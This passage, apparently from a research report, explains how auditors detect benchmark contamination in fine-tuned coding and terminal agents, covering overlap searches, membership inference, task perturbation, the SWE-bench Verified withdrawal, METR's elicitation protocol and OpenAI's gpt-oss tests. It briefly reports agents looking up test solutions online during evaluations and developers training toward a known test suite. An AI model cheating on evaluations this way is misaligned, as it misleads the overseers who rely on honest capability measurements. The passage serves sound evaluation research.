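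The training method affects how directly a model learns from each part of the training data. In supervised fine-tuning, developers often exclude tool outputs from the training loss, so the model reads them but does not learn to reproduce them. In *TrajLong*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead trained on every token, including text from tool outputs and files, which makes any leaked solution in a tool output a direct training target. A leaked solution still deserves attention when developers exclude tool outputs from the loss, because the agent's next edit may copy it.

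If a developer kept no runs from reinforcement learning, the auditor can compare each training environment's prompt, starting files, checker and expected result with those of the test tasks. This would be fairly easy with the training tasks that Hu and colleagues built. A program first generates the correct final answer, then derives the input files and the checker from it, so every task comes with an exact answer to compare with the test task's answer.

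### Removing a run and everything made from it

Once an auditor confirms a match, dropping the whole run, every other run on the same task, and all training examples derived from any of them is safer than cutting only the matching passage. An agent that reads a solution at turn 12 may write it in different words at turn 30. If the auditor deletes only turn 12, the model still learns the solution from turn 30, but without seeing the evidence that led to it.

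Those derived examples can be hard to recognise. Peng and colleagues convert trajectories into three kinds of long reading exercise. The model may have to reproduce a passage that the agent found, combine facts from several documents, or state the contents of a file after an edit. If a run repaired a test repository, its original instruction could therefore be replaced by a new question whose correct answer is the repaired file. Before the conversion, Peng and colleagues also replace sensitive names, clarify instructions and tidy up tool outputs. These steps are sensible, but they can remove the strings that an auditor would search for. The search should therefore cover the raw runs, and each derived example should carry the identifier of the run it came from.

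*Agent-Reflex* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that can leave no link in the text between a training example and its source. The method compares successful and failed runs on the same task and extracts a rule for recovering from the failure. It then restores the environment to the moment before the mistake, gives the model the rule as a hint, and, if the continuation succeeds, saves it without the hint. If the rule came from a contaminated run, the model would learn behaviour that the hint produced, and no text search could trace the example to its source.

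Tasks generated from other tasks can inherit their overlap with the test set. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* describes TerminalHorizon, a system that generates command-line tasks and then extends them with further requirements. One task about reorganising a photo library became the parent of two lines of harder tasks, each three generations long. If a parent task duplicates a test task, its descendants may include the test task as one part of a longer job, so they should be removed along with the parent.

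Removing every run of a matched task loses little training data when matches are rare. TerminalHorizon's fine-tuning set has 2,852 runs, with at most two for each task, so dropping a task removes no more than 0.07% of them. Much more data is lost if the search flags hundreds of tasks for sharing a standard sentence, so the auditor should rule out such matches before removing any tasks.

### What agent developers checked in 2026

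Three teams that trained command-line agents in 2026 published the results of overlap checks. All three compared only instructions, not trajectories or environment files.

| Training data | Training tasks | Test sets | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMAX-13K | 13,565 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 and TB-Lite | 13-word sequences | 0% overlap |
| TEV-GYM | 1,170 | Terminal-Bench 2.1, 3.0 and 4.0; ALE-CM | 13- and 8-word sequences, word similarity | No shared sequences |
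| TerminalHorizon | 1,535 | 3,251 items in 12 benchmark groups | 13- and 14-word sequences, two similarity measures, a model judge | No duplicates among 190 judged pairs |

*TMAX* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) flagged a training task if its description shared any run of 13 words with a test description, and found no such tasks. The paper applied the same check to six other training sets, and five also had 0% overlap. The sixth, TerminalTraj, had 0.5% overlap with Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 0.2% with TB-Lite. A check that nearly every dataset passes does little to distinguish clean data from contaminated data. The overlap in TerminalTraj also didn't produce a suspicious score. A 9-billion-parameter model trained on it solved 15.9% of Terminal-Bench 2.1, down from 20.5% before training.

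The check also did not cover the source files and tests that come with tasks in TMAX-13K, or the images, recordings and compiled programs that come with some of them. Ivison and colleagues used Terminal-Bench 2.1 for most of their evaluations but did not check it separately, because it is a modified version of 2.0.

Hu and colleagues tested their own method by comparing tasks from the same benchmark with one another, to see how much overlap the code would report between tasks known to be related. All 40 of the computing and mathematics tasks they used from Terminal-Bench 3.0 and 4.0 shared a 13-word run with another task in the same benchmark, because the tasks have a closing instruction in common. The measure finds reused text, whether or not the task is also reused. In ALE-CM, the 18 computing and mathematics tasks they used from a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam, only two tasks shared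 such a run with another. The other 16 would therefore pass the sequence test even if the rest of their own benchmark were in the training data.

In Hu and colleagues' word-similarity figures, the highest similarity between an ALE-CM task and any training prompt was 0.38, slightly above the highest between two ALE-CM tasks, 0.34. This may be partly because each task was compared with 1,170 training prompts but only 17 other test tasks. The typical test task was less similar to its closest training prompt (0.22) than to its closest neighbour in the benchmark (0.28). The training data and ALE-CM are still related, because Hu and colleagues deliberately covered the same seven subject areas. For Terminal-Bench 3.0 and 4.0, the highest similarity to a training prompt was 0.18, about half the highest similarity within either benchmark. The Terminal-Bench scores, which also improved, are therefore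 better evidence of transfer.

Hu and colleagues also generate each environment from a random seed and use hashes to confirm that no two have the same files. This rules out verbatim copies, and they claim no more than that. A new seed changes names, values and the location of errors, but it can leave the workflow unchanged.

The check of TerminalHorizon's data was the most complete of the three. Besides looking for word sequences, it ranked pairs by the Jaccard similarity of their five-word runs and by TF-IDF, which compares the words in two texts and gives rare words more weight. The highest scores were very low, at 0.006 and 0.083 respectively. A language model then read 190 of the closest pairs and labeled every one "non-contaminated", rather than "contaminated" or "uncertain". Including the "uncertain" label is a good idea because it gives a human reviewer a list of cases to start with.

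But the 190 pairs involve at most 190 of the 3,251 test items, or 6%. The method took the closest few pairs for each benchmark, not for each item, so GSM8K's 1,319 mathematics problems supplied only 15 pairs. It also chose every pair by shared words or symbols, so a test task reworded as thoroughly as the gzip example might never have reached the judge. Using embedding search to find the 20 closest training tasks for each test item would have produced about 65,000 pairs, a manageable number for a language model to judge.

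The judge also used a narrow definition, which counted copies, light paraphrases and tasks with only the names changed, but not tasks that shared common methods. By that standard, the binary-string problem and the list-sum problem would probably count as different tasks, whereas Spiesberger and colleagues count them as duplicates. Two audits can therefore report very different amounts of contamination in the same data, so a published result needs to include the judge's instructions.

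The origin of Dong and colleagues' data is at least as informative as its wording. Their first training stage uses 557 environments, each with its own database, tools and 60 tasks. They file the recovery rules by environment, which makes it practical to hold out or remove a whole environment along with everything learned from it. But they modelled their simulated tool failures on 24,510 error messages from nine public agent benchmarks, so an auditor should check whether any of the nine is also used in the final evaluation. Their reinforcement-learning tasks come from EnvScaler, and one of their tests is τ²-bench. As described earlier, Wang and colleagues suspected an overlap between these two datasets. Comparing Dong and colleagues' own environments with τ²-bench would not reveal overlap inherited from EnvScaler.

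### False alarms and judge errors

A judge misses some duplicates and wrongly flags some pairs that are not duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues tested their judge on 190 hand-labelled pairs. It recognised at least 96% of the pairs that posed the same task, but it missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs and 16.5% of the MBPP pairs in which the test problem was a special case of a broader training problem. It wrongly flagged up to 5.5% of the pairs that were not duplicates.

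If a judge wrongly flags 5.5% of unrelated pairs, the number of false alarms depends on how many such pairs it sees. TerminalHorizon's 1,535 training tasks and 3,251 test items form almost 5 million pairs. Judging all of them could produce about 270,000 false alarms, which would make any real duplicates hard to find. Judging only the 65,000 closest pairs could still produce about 3,600, enough to justify a second check by a stronger model or a person. False alarms make up a smaller share of the flagged pairs when more of the candidates are real duplicates. Among the closest 0.1% of training items for MBPP problems, about 40% were real duplicates. At that share, if the judge also finds 90% of duplicates, about 92% of the pairs it flags would be real duplicates.

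Short sequences produce more false alarms than long ones. The check of TerminalHorizon's data found 405 pairs that shared a run of eight words or symbols, more than half of them with a set of cipher puzzles. Since such runs are often common formulas or commands, the check used them only to choose pairs for the judge. Another precaution is, before matching, to delete any sentence that recurs across many tasks. That would have removed the closing instruction that linked the Terminal-Bench tasks.

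A smaller model trained only for this decision could reduce the compute needed for large searches. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned one classifier for MBPP and another for CodeForces. The classifiers detected 89% and 84% of the duplicates in a validation set, and about 97% of the pairs they flagged were duplicates. The larger judge supplied the labels, so these figures measure agreement with that judge, including its mistakes.

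### What "0% overlap" can establish

A result of 0% overlap by 13-word sequences means that no training text compared shares 13 consecutive words with any test text compared. The larger the share of reworded test tasks the method would catch, the stronger the evidence that the training texts contain none. If the method catches each duplicate independently with probability r, it misses all k duplicates with probability (1 − r)ᵏ.

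For CodeForces duplicates, r was 6.09%. At that rate, the sequence test would miss all of ten duplicates 53% of the time, and it would take 48 duplicates to bring the chance of a clean result below 5%. For MBPP duplicates, r was 0.10%, and it would take about 3,000. Terminal tasks have different instructions from either benchmark, so these rates can't be applied directly to TMAX-13K or TEV-GYM. But they show that a sequence test can find no matches even when the training data contains many reworded test tasks.

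An auditor can measure r by planting duplicates. Someone who isn't running the search rewrites 50 test tasks and hides them in a copy of the training data, some as instructions and others as tool outputs or edited files. If the full search finds 45 of them, the estimate of r is 90%, with a 95% interval from about 78% to 97%. Even at the lower end, the search would miss both of two real duplicates of the same kind less than 5% of the time. Finding no duplicates with that search would be much stronger evidence of separation than finding 0% overlap in word sequences, but only for the kinds of rewording that were planted. The search would also miss the leaks through a teacher model's output described in the first section.

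## Testing a fine-tuned model when its training data cannot be seen

Many developers don't release their training data, so auditors can't search it for overlap with the test tasks. They can still question the model, watch it work, and sometimes read the probability it assigns to each token. Some audits look for signs that the model has seen a test task. Others change the task so that having seen it no longer helps. The second approach suits agents better, partly because reinforcement learning removes most of the signs that the first looks for.

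### Token probabilities

Membership inference means working out from a model's behaviour whether its training data included a particular text. The simplest version checks how much probability the model gives to the text as a whole. A common refinement, Min-K%, uses only the tokens the model least expected:

Min-K%(x) = (1/|E|) × Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁), summed over the tokens in E

Here E is the k% of tokens in text x with the lowest probabilities. Text that the model hasn't trained on usually contains a few very unlikely tokens, such as those in the parameter name `edit_only` in the Django task described earlier. Training on the text makes even those tokens more probable, so the text's score is closer to zero. Researchers rate such tests by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen training item scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

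The Min-K% test works after supervised fine-tuning but fails after reinforcement learning. Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on data that included 64 competition mathematics problems and held out 64 others. Min-K% had an AUC of 0.92 after two passes of supervised fine-tuning. After a matching amount of reinforcement learning, its AUC was 0.50, even though the model's accuracy lead on the practised problems over the held-out ones had grown from 1 point to 8. The reward depended only on the final answer, so training never pushed the model toward the wording of the reference solution, which is what Min-K% measures.

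Reinforcement learning can also hide an earlier leak. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, supervised fine-tuning on half of each of six benchmarks left traces that probability tests detected with an average AUC of about 0.73. A short period of reinforcement learning on clean problems weakened every detection method tested, and longer training weakened them further. The contaminated model still benefited from the leak, averaging 45.6% on the six benchmarks, against 40.5% for a model trained on clean data at both stages.

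The same paper found that most detection methods performed close to chance when the leak came in the last stage of training, through supervised fine-tuning of an already strong reasoning model on worked solutions. The tuned model had also become more confident on unseen questions from the same benchmark, so leaked and unseen questions looked alike. A comparison between halves of MuSR failed for a similar reason in the experiments with planted duplicates.

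### Tests built for reinforcement learning

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, looked for a different trace. Reinforcement learning tends to narrow a model to one way of solving each problem it practised. Their method, Self-Critique, has three steps:

1. The model solves the problem, and the auditor records its uncertainty at each token.
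2. The auditor shows the model its own answer and asks for a different solution.
3. The auditor compares the two records of uncertainty. If they are very similar, the model probably practised the problem.

Self-Critique's average AUC was 0.70 on one 7-billion-parameter model and 0.64 on another, while the ordinary probability tests ranged from 0.42 to 0.53. Self-Critique was therefore better than guessing, but not accurate enough to show that any particular task was in the training data. Two of the four problem sets came from the AIME competitions, which have only 30 problems a year, so the AUCs for those sets have standard errors of about 0.1.

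An auditor with the checkpoint from just before reinforcement learning can do better. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*, had both versions of a model attempt each problem several times. They measured how much the success rate changed and how far the token probabilities shifted, then trained a small classifier on these measurements to tell practised problems from unseen ones. Its AUC ranged from 0.71 to 0.84. At a setting meant to flag only 0.1% of unseen problems, it caught 7% to 15% of the practised ones. The main test had only 508 problems, so 0.1% is less than one false alarm, and the true false-alarm rate could be several times higher.

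The classifier did best on problems the model was still learning, with AUCs of 0.77 to 0.94. On problems both versions always solved, it performed close to chance. Its false alarms were mostly easy problems that the model had improved on without practising. Liu and colleagues report an AUC of about 0.7 on a tool-use dataset, the result closest to agent work. But their main results depend on labelled examples of practised and unpractised problems from the same source, which a real auditor would rarely have.

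### Published order and canary strings

Two older tests produce very few false alarms, but they detect only copies of benchmark files. *Proving test set contamination in black-box language models* (Oren et al., 2024) introduced the first. If a benchmark file lists its items in an arbitrary order, a model that never saw the file is no more likely to give the highest probability to that order than to any other. The auditor compares the probability the model gives to the whole file in its published order with the probabilities it gives to many shuffled versions. If the published order gets a higher probability than all of 999 shuffled versions, the chance of that happening without exposure is 1 in 1,000.

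The test's guarantee fails if the items are sorted by some rule, such as by date or repository. The test also needs token probabilities, and the model must have been trained on many items in sequence. That can happen when a developer trains on raw web text. Fine-tuning usually presents tasks one at a time in random order, so the test would not detect that a model had been trained on them.

A canary string is a long random code that a benchmark's designer puts in every file. Developers can search their training data for the code and remove the files that contain it, and an auditor can check whether a model can complete the code. Nobody could guess it, so a correct completion proves that the model saw the code somewhere, although perhaps only in a discussion of the benchmark. Failure to complete it is little evidence that the model hasn't seen the tasks, because someone may have copied them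 without the code. For tasks taken from public software, the original fix is also already on the web without a canary.

### Asking for what the model was not shown

An auditor can also show the model part of a task and ask for the rest. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes a typical version, in which the auditor shows the model, for example, the first 60% of a problem, then measures how much of the missing text it reproduces and how often it still answers correctly. Correct answers to partly shown problems are hard to explain unless the model has seen those problems before.

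A model's failure to complete the text is much weaker evidence about its training data than success is. When *KMMMU* (2026) gave three leading models the first 35% of Korean exam questions, the models usually didn't attempt a faithful continuation. *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (2025) found almost no word-for-word recall of Adult and Titanic, two of the most widely used teaching datasets in machine learning, but another of its tests did find contamination.

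Correct guesses can also be mistaken for memory. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites earlier work in which models, without seeing the code, named the file that needed repair up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified and up to 53% of the time on repositories outside the benchmark. Only the difference between the two rates is evidence that the models had been exposed to the benchmark.

### The withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified

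An audit of this kind led OpenAI to stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. In the first of its two parts, at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks, chosen from the benchmark's 500 because OpenAI's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks, mostly tests that required unstated details or checked for functions the task never mentioned. The faulty tasks make up at least 16% of the whole benchmark.

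In the second part, GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, as described in the first section. GPT-5 had the reference fix and the tests for each task. It could change its prompts after every reply and write the opening words of the questioned model's answer. One judge model rated how much new detail each reply contained, and another checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the answer. OpenAI staff then read the strongest cases.

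Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and method changed in a fix to Astropy, an astronomy library, and quoted the comment and code that the fix removed. Gemini's Django reply also included wording from the task description.

OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected exposure to it, and it advised other developers to stop reporting scores too. The transcripts prove exposure for the tasks they cover. The broader conclusion is less certain, because OpenAI didn't publish the share of tasks that each model could recall or estimate how many points recall had added. It also didn't report asking the same questions about tasks newer than the models, which would have shown how often a lucky guess can be mistaken for recall.

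*Schrödinger's Code Repository* gives some of the missing figures for other models. Its human judges revealed each task piece by piece and found clear signs of leakage in over 65% of tasks for every model, and recall of the actual fix or tests in over 18%. The second figure is more reliable because the first includes file names, which models can often guess.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. The same questioning had found fewer and milder cases there, and no model could produce a complete fix. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) recounts that OpenAI retracted the recommendation five months later, in July, because of the broken tasks mentioned in the first section. By then, the best score on the benchmark's public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Ganhotra also complains that OpenAI released no task-by-task labels from either audit,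 so outsiders can't recalculate scores using only the sound tasks that models did not recall.

### Changing the task

To estimate how much exposure raised a score, an auditor can alter the test and measure how far the score falls. Different changes remove different kinds of help:

| What the auditor changes | What a lower score suggests the agent relied on |
|---|---|
| Wording of the instruction | The exact text of the task |
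| Names of files, classes and functions | Familiarity with the repository |
| Names and formats of tools | The interface used in training |
| Database records that determine the answer | A remembered answer |
| The task, within the same family | A remembered solution |
| The task family | Practice at that kind of task |

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* made several of these changes to SWE-bench Verified. A translation layer gave the agent consistent new names for everything specific to the repository, and restored the original names in the agent's commands before running them. Other changes reworded the bug report, reordered the code within files and rewrote the code around the bug without changing what it did. All the changes together lowered four models' scores by 6.0 to 14.4 points. In the three models tested on each change separately, rewording lowered scores by at most 2 points, while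 renaming lowered them by 6.0 to 7.4. An audit that only rewords instructions would have missed most of the effect.

Some of that loss may reflect general knowledge of the codebase rather than leaked tasks. To check whether the disguise itself made tasks harder, the paper disguised 110 repairs newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 17.3% with or without the disguise, and needed only 8% more actions with it, compared with 76% more on SWE-bench Verified. The equal scores alone are weak evidence, since a loss in the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified would have been only four or five tasks. The difference in actions strengthens the case that familiarity, rather than difficulty, caused most of the drop.

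Changing the database gives a clearer signal. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026) studied agents with a memory that persists between tasks by editing the records that determine the right answer, without telling the agents, and keeping an unchanged version for comparison. An auditor could do the same to test for knowledge stored in a model's weights. If the task is to find a shop's best-selling product of 2022, the auditor alters the sales records so that a different product comes first and updates the checker to match. An agent that still reports the old product has almost certainly remembered it instead of looking it up.

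New tasks rule out remembered solutions if the auditor writes them after the developer has frozen the model. The best-known precedent is GSM1k (2024), for which researchers at the data company Scale AI wrote over a thousand school mathematics problems to match GSM8K. Several model families did worse on the new problems, while many leading models scored about the same. Matching difficulty is harder for agent tasks, which can range from a two-line repair to days of work. GPT-5.4-mini solved 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified and 17.3% of the newer repairs, but nobody can say how much of that gap comes from harder tasks.

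If a model has been trained on a whole family of tasks, a new task from that family can't reveal that training. In *Hubble* (2025), models trained on planted test items did no better on slightly altered versions, so testing them on those versions would have exposed the training. But Olmo 3's gains from training on half of MuSR would probably have carried over to new MuSR stories, and only a new family of tasks could have shown how narrow those gains were.

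### Comparing the tuned model with the untuned one

A lower score on an altered test can also mean that the altered test is harder, or that the base model saw the original years ago. Running the untuned model on both versions helps to separate these explanations from exposure during fine-tuning. If T is the tuned model's score and U the untuned model's, the quantity of interest is:

excess drop = (T original − T altered) − (U original − U altered)

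Added difficulty and exposure from before fine-tuning should lower both models' scores by similar amounts. The difference between the two drops is therefore roughly the effect of the reliance on the original version that fine-tuning added.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, provide the data for such a calculation. They fine-tuned four open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on recorded trajectories. They tested each model before and after tuning, using the original tool names and two sets of new names, one of synonyms and one of meaningless symbols. Every tool kept its full description. The table averages the results across the four models and the two sets of new names.

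| Environment | Untuned, original | Untuned, renamed | Tuned, original | Tuned, renamed | Excess drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 31.6 | 32.1 | 45.6 | 26.7 | 19.4 |
| SciWorld | 50.4 | 44.6 | 83.5 | 57.3 | 20.4 |
| WebShop | 16.2 | 12.6 | 86.9 | 76.4 | 6.9 |

Fine-tuning seemed to improve ALFWorld scores by 14 points with the original tools, but when the tools were renamed, the tuned models scored 5 points lower than the untuned ones. In WebShop, about nine-tenths of the gain remained after renaming. The comparison needs untuned models because renaming sometimes hurts models that never trained on the trajectories. On another version of WebShop, GPT-5-mini's score fell from 36.2 to 1.3 when symbols replaced the tool names.

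In the transcripts, a tuned agent kept trying to click after Gu and colleagues renamed WebShop's "click" command to "press", even though the environment listed the valid commands. Untuned agents almost never called a tool by its old name. If an agent calls a tool that its instructions don't mention, an auditor has direct evidence of where it trained and doesn't need to compare scores.

An excess drop in score after the tools are renamed shows that the model depends on the interface, which can happen even when no test task leaked. A model with no excess drop may still have been trained on test tasks. *One Task, Many Interfaces* (2026) trains agents on relabelled, duplicated and reordered tools so that such changes no longer affect their performance. If a developer trained a model that way on the test tasks, renaming the tools would not reveal the leak, so the auditor should also change the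 answers or the tasks.

The altered test must still be fair. *AgentPerturb* (2026) keeps each benchmark's own checker where possible, because the checker grades the final result rather than the exact steps. It also has a second model review every change. An auditor should also choose tasks that the untuned model sometimes solves, because a score near zero cannot fall much.

The cancellation is only approximate. In Kocyigit and Yildirim's experiments, fine-tuning on clean data brought out the effect of test items that had leaked much earlier, so a tester who sees an excess drop could wrongly attribute that effect to the fine-tuning data. A copy of the base model fine-tuned on data known to be clean would be a better comparison than the untuned model, though it requires another training run.

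Small tests also make the excess drop imprecise. With 60 independent tasks and a plausible standard deviation of 0.7 in the task-by-task differences, the 95% margin of error is about 18 percentage points either way. It would be wider if some tasks came from the same family.

### Reading the runs

Some signs of exposure appear only in the transcript. An agent might open the right file before searching for it, use a name that appears nowhere in the task, or submit a correct repair without reading the code. None of these is proof by itself, since a skilled programmer also goes straight to a familiar fault. They are strongest as evidence when the detail is arbitrary, like `edit_only`, and when the same agent investigates normally on newer tasks.

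*Cross-Context Verification* proposes having the model solve each task several times in separate sessions and treating nearly identical solutions as a sign of possible memorisation. However, solutions can also match because an easy repair has few possible solutions, or because reinforcement learning makes answers more alike even on problems the model never practised. *SWE Atlas* (2026) instead compares agents' successful work with the reference solutions. In its test-writing tasks, the two typically shared only about 10% of their added lines. *SWE Atlas* acknowledges that this doesn't rule out memorisation, because an agent can remember an idea and write it differently.

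When an agent answers correctly without any investigation, the answer may also have come from the web. Hamin and Edelman at CAISI, the AI evaluation centre within the US standards institute NIST, found that agents with internet access sometimes look up solutions during a test. CAISI treats this separately from training-data contamination because it can happen even with tasks newer than the model. An auditor should check the record of network access before blaming the fine-tuning.

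### How much a clean result is worth

When a test looks for traces, a positive result is usually much stronger evidence than a negative one. Suppose a test catches 10% of leaked tasks and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean ones, and the auditor initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular task leaked. That chance rises to 99% if the test flags the task, but falls only to 47% if it doesn't. Checking many tasks helps when the leak is large. By the same calculation as for data searches, if ten tasks leaked, the test would miss all of them 35% of the time, but if 60 leaked, it would miss all of them less than 1% of the time.

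Those catch rates come from other models, so an auditor should measure them on the model in question. The auditor can fine-tune a copy of the model on a known set of tasks, using the developer's method, and count how many of those tasks the audit finds. If the developer used supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, the trial needs both stages, because the second can hide traces of the first. If the audit finds few of the known tasks in the copy, then finding none in the real model is almost no evidence that the model wasn't trained on test tasks.

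Good performance on tasks written after the freeze is stronger evidence, because it doesn't depend on detecting a leak. If the model solves 35% of them, memory of those tasks can't have raised the figure, whatever the training data contained. The original score may still be inflated, and practice on the same task families or with the same tools may have raised the new one. To learn whether the 35% would hold for other kinds of work, the auditor would have to write tasks from families the developer is unlikely to have used, and would have to guess which those are without seeing the training data.

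## How evaluators have separated data in fine-tuned capability tests

An evaluator who fine-tunes a model knows which task families it practised during fine-tuning. Even so, few evaluators have published a capability test that involved fine-tuning an agent, and fewer have explained how they separated the training tasks from the scored ones. METR wrote a detailed protocol for such tests in 2024, and OpenAI published a full experiment in 2025.

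### METR's protocol

METR's guidelines begin with basic fine-tuning for following instructions, using tools and pursuing a goal. The evaluator then improves the agent using a development suite of tasks and runs it on a separate test suite. METR suggests taking fine-tuning data from another set of training tasks, so that the agent doesn't overfit to the development tasks.

The evaluator sorts the agent's failures into three types, which determine what repairs are allowed once the test has begun.

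| Type of failure | Examples | What the evaluator may do about it in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | Refusing on ethical grounds; malformed commands; submitting unchecked work with plenty of budget left | Fix it and rerun the task, patch it and continue, or count the run as a success |
| Real | Reasoning wrongly about a difficult technical concept; losing track of earlier information | Nothing, after a good-faith attempt to fix it on the development suite |
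| Trade-off | Checking every step so carefully that the budget runs out | Either treat it as spurious, or try to fix it on the development suite and let remaining failures stand |

METR allows repairs to spurious failures because the same fix should work on nearly any set of tasks. One sign of a spurious failure is that the agent repeatedly errs in the same direction, such as always assuming that tasks are easier than they are. If a browsing tool fails on one particular web page, METR classes the apparent bug as a trade-off, because special code for that page could overfit the agent.

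The permitted repairs can give very different scores. Suppose an agent refuses six of 60 test tasks and solves 35% of the tasks it attempts. Counting the refusals as successes would add 10 percentage points to its score, while removing the refusals and rerunning those tasks would add about 3.5. METR acknowledges that the method will overestimate ability if evaluators wrongly treat failures as spurious, and that finding and correcting failures may take a lot of work.

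The evaluator stops work on the development suite after dealing with every spurious failure and meeting one of two further conditions. Either they have addressed all the other major types of failure, or they have fixed the five biggest causes and found new ones emerging. An outside reviewer can then read the test transcripts and check that the rules allowed each remaining failure to be left unfixed.

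METR treats a development score well above the test score as a warning of overfitting, especially if the agent fails in different ways on the two suites. The evaluator should then try a version of the agent that is less closely fitted to the development tasks. What the check can detect depends on how the suites differ, and METR sets no rule for that. In the earlier 120-task example, an agent would score 60% on practised families and 35% on new ones. The warning would appear if the development suite came from practised families and the test suite from new ones. If both suites came from practised families, both scores would be 60% and there would be no warning.

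The guidelines also require specific evidence before an evaluator excludes a task as memorised. A high score compared with other tasks isn't enough. METR accepts, for example, long verbatim quotation of an existing solution, a high score despite poor reasoning, a working program written without debugging on a task that normally needs it, or knowledge that the solution was in the fine-tuning data. If the evidence suggests that memorisation raised the score significantly, the evaluator drops the task and recalculates the weights of the others.

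This bar protects against a developer discarding the tasks its model did best on to get a low score. For the same reason, METR says that decisions about which runs to exclude or repeat should not lower the total. But a model that practised a test task through reinforcement learning may never quote the solution and may reason well about it, so without the training records, evaluators would probably keep its score.

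METR said it had not yet run a full evaluation with this method or confirmed by experiment that the three types of failure behave as expected. It called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

### What METR has done since

METR's later evaluations have used parts of the protocol. When METR tested OpenAI's o1-preview in 2024, it could not confidently set an upper limit on the model's capabilities. One reason, quoted in *Surprising misuse and alignment relevant excerpts*, a commentary on the model's system card, was that many failures still looked fixable after work on the scaffold. According to the commentary, METR had the model for only about ten days.

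The separation is easier to see in METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025). METR tested this open-weight model on 83 held-out tasks and used a separate development suite to improve the scaffold. It grouped test tasks that shared a setup and scoring system into 37 families, most of them private. It weighted each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of nine tasks counts as much as three single tasks. In describing the two suites, METR doesn't say whether they share any families.

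Seven of the 83 tasks came from RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, and METR also reported a separate score on six of these. METR had no development set for RE-Bench and had found its general development suite to be a poor guide to performance on AI research. It therefore did less elicitation and chose between two scaffolds based on initial runs, presumably on the test problems themselves.

METR did not fine-tune DeepSeek-V3 for agent work, and its report is inconsistent about how much that mattered. METR speculates in the summary that more elicitation, such as fine-tuning for agency, wouldn't significantly change the results, but later speculates that basic training of this kind could significantly increase the model's abilities as an agent.

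To check for contamination, METR compared the model's scores on public GPQA questions, reworded versions of them, and 18 unreleased GPQA questions. The model did about as well on the reworded questions as on the public ones, and around 10% better on the unreleased ones. With so few unreleased questions, the margin of error is over 20 points. GPQA is also a question-and-answer test, so the result is weak evidence about whether agent tasks leaked into the training data.

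A developer can train for a private test without seeing its tasks if the subject matter is known. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of METR's measurements, points out that a developer could collect many prompts on machine learning and cybersecurity, which METR's suite is known to cover, and fine-tune on those. Only 14 tasks fell in the range of task lengths that the critique considered most important, so one more success would raise the success rate in that range by about 7 percentage points.

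For its evaluation of GPT-5, METR asked OpenAI to answer an "assurance checklist". METR (2025) reports that the answers increased its confidence that the measured capabilities were not misleading. A developer can give such answers without sharing its training data, but the evaluator has to take them largely on trust.

METR has also published a small experiment in which Nishimura-Gasparian (2026) fine-tuned four reasoning models on 240 examples of following instructions about how to write their reasoning, such as to avoid certain words. The average success rate on a different suite of tasks rose from 2.9% to 8.8%. The gain is evidence of transfer because the training and test suites were separate, but it concerns control over reasoning, not autonomous work.

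Evaluators can also avoid the problem by not fine-tuning the model. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* gets untuned models to act as agents partly by starting them with short stretches of trajectory. Evaluators would still have to make sure these stretches don't reveal solutions to test tasks.

### OpenAI's gpt-oss experiment

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model with downloadable weights, its researchers fine-tuned a near-final version to estimate what a capable attacker could do with it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests, which covered cybersecurity and biology. The cybersecurity tests are closer to an autonomy test because the agent worked in a terminal over many steps.

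Most of the tasks were capture-the-flag challenges, security puzzles in which the solver must find a hidden string called a flag. Wallace and colleagues took them from public competitions and divided the data as follows:

- For training, they used 264 challenges at high-school and college level or with no assigned level.
- To decide when to stop training, they used Cybench, a public benchmark, after removing a few challenges that overlapped with their other sets.
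- For the final score, they held out the professional-level challenges.
- As a further test, they used five simulated computer networks, in which the agent had to chain together several steps of an attack.

They also had to stop the agent from looking up answers, since it could browse the web. They used another model, o3, to list the domains that hosted solutions or source code for each challenge, and blocked those domains. They also blocked pages that contained a challenge's flag and, in most cases, pages that contained its name. They saw no cheating through the browser. These measures can't remove solutions that may have been in the model's original training text.

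Fine-tuning raised the score on professional challenges by less than the margin of error, and o3 still did at least as well on every test. In the simulated networks, every model scored 0% unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's successful runs, along with several ways of using more attempts, but none of these added more than four points.

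The evaluators chose the stopping point using Cybench, so the professional challenges didn't influence that choice. But the professional challenges are the same kind of puzzle as the training ones, and the agent attempted them with the same sort of terminal and browser. They differ mainly in content and difficulty, which makes this an item split with harder items in the test, by the standards described earlier. Xi and colleagues found that practice on easy tasks could greatly improve a small model's score on hard ones in the same environment, so the split alone doesn't explain why gpt-oss gained so little.

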